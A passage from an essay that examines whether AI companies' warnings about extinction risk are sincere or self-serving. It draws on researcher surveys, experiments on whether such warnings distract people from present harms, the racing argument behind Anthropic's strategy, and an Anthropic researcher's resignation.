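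Altman's post is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because he could have had something to gain from it before he had a product. Within a year he was helping to start OpenAI, which sought donations and recruits partly by arguing that somebody responsible had to work on this danger. He sounded much more cheerful as the company grew, and said in November 2023 that he didn't think humanity would go extinct. A cynic would say he used the fear while it was useful, but he could have changed his mind, and by September 2026 he was warning the United Nations.

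Scientists outside the companies provide better evidence. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, and academics also benefit when their field seems important. Still, most had no shares in AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could criticize the industry freely.

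If warnings were good marketing, we would expect more technology executives to give them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips nearly every AI company buys, told The New Yorker that AI is "no different than how microwaves work". But a warning might help a smaller company stand out as careful and do nothing for Nvidia, so the lack of warnings from these executives is better evidence about the industry in general than about Anthropic.

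Warning people about AI is also a strange way to avoid regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that this strategy would be risky, because worried voters and politicians are likely to demand more regulation of today's products. California came close to adopting new rules in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI and Google had opposed the bill, although their AI chiefs had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Their opposition makes the signatures look less serious, but it doesn't fit the theory that they were frightening people in order to get strict laws.

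Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, also challenged the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say it attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and shifts companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The group asked whether each of these effects exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than extinction warnings, and point out that more money could also pay for work on present harms. They also note that the governor who vetoed California's bill on catastrophic AI risks signed other bills on deepfakes.

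Risto Uuk and his co-authors found the distraction argument "largely unsupported", but conceded that some trade-offs are possible. For instance, cleaning biased material out of a model's training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's extreme risks, so the group isn't entirely neutral. Warnings could also attract investment even though evidence for this is lacking.

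### An experiment on distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings distract ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. Some people read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

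If the warnings distracted people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs, those who had read about extinction should have become less worried about these problems. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. With that many, three or four would usually pass the standard test for significance by luck.

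| What people rated | February (3,000 in the US) | May (1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK) | June (4,800 in the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms, from 1 to 10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms, from 1 to 10 | | -0.42* | +0.11* |

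Only the fall of 0.42 in May looks like distraction. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. In that experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe. Hoes concludes cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

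These experiments can't settle Kayser-Bril's accusation, because it is about governments. A person can rate two worries highly at once, but a legislature has limited time for debate and an agency has a limited number of inspectors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also had participants read headlines only once, briefly, and did not measure whether the warnings changed their trust in AI companies.

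### Sincere and profitable at once

Many critics accept that the warnings are sincere. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) says so outright about Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic research leader who agreed with him. It calls their warnings "criti-hype", a word coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Serazio also thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, whether or not anyone intends them to be.

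Coxon has the best claim to sincerity, because speaking out cost him money. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, as the company was preparing to go public. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still had a financial interest in the industry through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but few people would give up Anthropic shares just to promote the company.

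Coxon's resignation shows what he believed and probably what many of his colleagues believe. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but values Coxon's posts for showing how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Sincerity doesn't make a prediction correct, and Coxon's sincerity is weak evidence that chief executives are sincere, since they have kept their jobs and shares.

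A belief can become profitable without anyone planning it. Suppose 100 people start AI companies. Half think AI will transform or destroy the world, the other half think it will be a handy tool, and all of them say what they think. Investors give more money to the first half because their product sounds bigger. Ten years later, believers run most of the surviving companies, and their sincere talk of catastrophe has helped them raise money.

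Money can also affect what executives believe. An executive who has spent years telling investors that AI is extremely powerful may struggle to notice evidence that it isn't, or that the company should stop building it. Listeners who ask only whether Amodei is lying will miss this possibility.

Sincerity matters for trust mainly because it affects whether people think the company is honest. People who decide that a warning is a stunt will think the company dishonest, and will probably ignore the danger too. A warning they believe is sincere will make the company seem more honest, but will also make them wonder how it can justify continuing to build something it believes might kill them. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that it can't.

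### Why build it at all?

Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet. It expects others to build powerful AI whatever it does, and thinks it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. At the frontier, it can study the most capable models, set an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, and advise governments with some authority.

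The main objection is that every additional competitor makes the others hurry. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Anthropic's research and example cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 15 percent. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and this raises the reduced risk by a third, the chance returns to 20 percent and Anthropic has made the world no safer. If hurrying raises it by half, the chance is 22.5 percent, and the world would have been safer without the company. Nobody knows the real figures, and the people at Anthropic who estimate them have careers and fortunes that depend on the answer.

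The industry's history gives the objection some support. According to Jacobin, fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. People who feared what a less careful developer might do have thus repeatedly created another developer. In Anthropic's defense, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would be racing even without it, so its effect on the pace might be small. That was easier to argue when Anthropic was far behind than now, when it is among the leaders.

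As an insider, Coxon had seen the argument used. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that what sometimes seemed like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the situation as more a trap than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe in the danger but nobody believes they can stop alone.

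Coxon also objected that private companies shouldn't be making this decision by themselves. Better figures can't settle that objection, because it is about consent. A surgeon who is sure an operation will help still has to ask the patient. Similarly, even if Anthropic is right that its bet lowers the risk, it is betting with the lives of people who never agreed to it.

If Anthropic's argument is right, building AI is no reason to distrust it, and people should judge it by how carefully it builds. But if the objection is right, Anthropic could be honest and skilled and still be a bad company to rely on, because its judgment fails on the most important question.

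The argument "better us than them" doesn't show whether a company is sincere, because a careless company could say the same about its competitors. But a company that really felt trapped in a race should be unusually keen on anything that would let everyone slow down together, even if that meant losing its lead. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, but the company has shared a draft bill with Congress that would override parts of state AI laws.

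### If a true warning costs trust

If Hubinger is right that there is more than a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, Anthropic has a strong duty to say so, even if that makes people trust the company less. Nobody can escape this danger by refusing to use Claude. Most people can protect themselves only by pressing their governments to act, and for that they need to know what the developers know. Tobacco executives faced a similar choice in 1953, with less at stake. They cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful and kept the trust of many customers for years, and some of those customers died because they kept smoking.

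Ng would reply that the danger is mostly hype. If he is right, the duty to give a true warning doesn't apply. But a warning can be worth giving even if it will probably turn out to be wrong. The title of a 2024 article, *Big bang, low bar*, sums up the principle that a larger possible harm needs less evidence before people should take it seriously. The article answers a Nature editorial that dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering. People follow the same principle when they evacuate a building for a bomb threat that is almost certainly a hoax. But it could excuse almost any alarm, so a company that relies on it ought to say how sure it is and why. Hubinger at least gave a number and made clear that it was his own estimate.

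A more troubling reason for silence is that warnings might increase the danger. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the Nature editorial argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for the technology. A general who hears that AI could overpower humanity may want their own country to have it first. The company could instead warn officials in private, but then voters couldn't judge whether the officials responded properly or whether the company used the meeting to ask for favors.

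The choice also looks different once we separate being trusted from deserving trust. A company deserves trust when it is competent, honest and concerned for others, whether or not people believe it is. Cigarette makers in the 1950s had a good deal of trust they didn't deserve, while a careful company in an unpopular industry might deserve more trust than it gets. Advertising can change how much people trust a company without changing how much trust it deserves, which only its conduct can change.

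A true warning can therefore lower trust and leave the public better off. Hubinger also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving it would mean finding a way to make AI that is far more capable than people act as people intend. Someone who reads this and becomes less willing to rely on Anthropic has understood it correctly. If the company treated that reaction as a communications problem, it would be trying to win back trust after one of its own research leaders had given people good reason to withhold it.

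It is different if trust falls because people think the warning is a trick. They may then be wrong about the company, and they are less likely to protect themselves. Anthropic could reduce this suspicion by letting outsiders check its evidence and by not announcing a danger and a product at the same time. Separating the two announcements is hard when the new product is the danger, as Anthropic said of Mythos. Ng and the executives he criticizes disagree about how dangerous AI is, but his advice that the field must be "genuinely worthy of trust" applies whoever is right.
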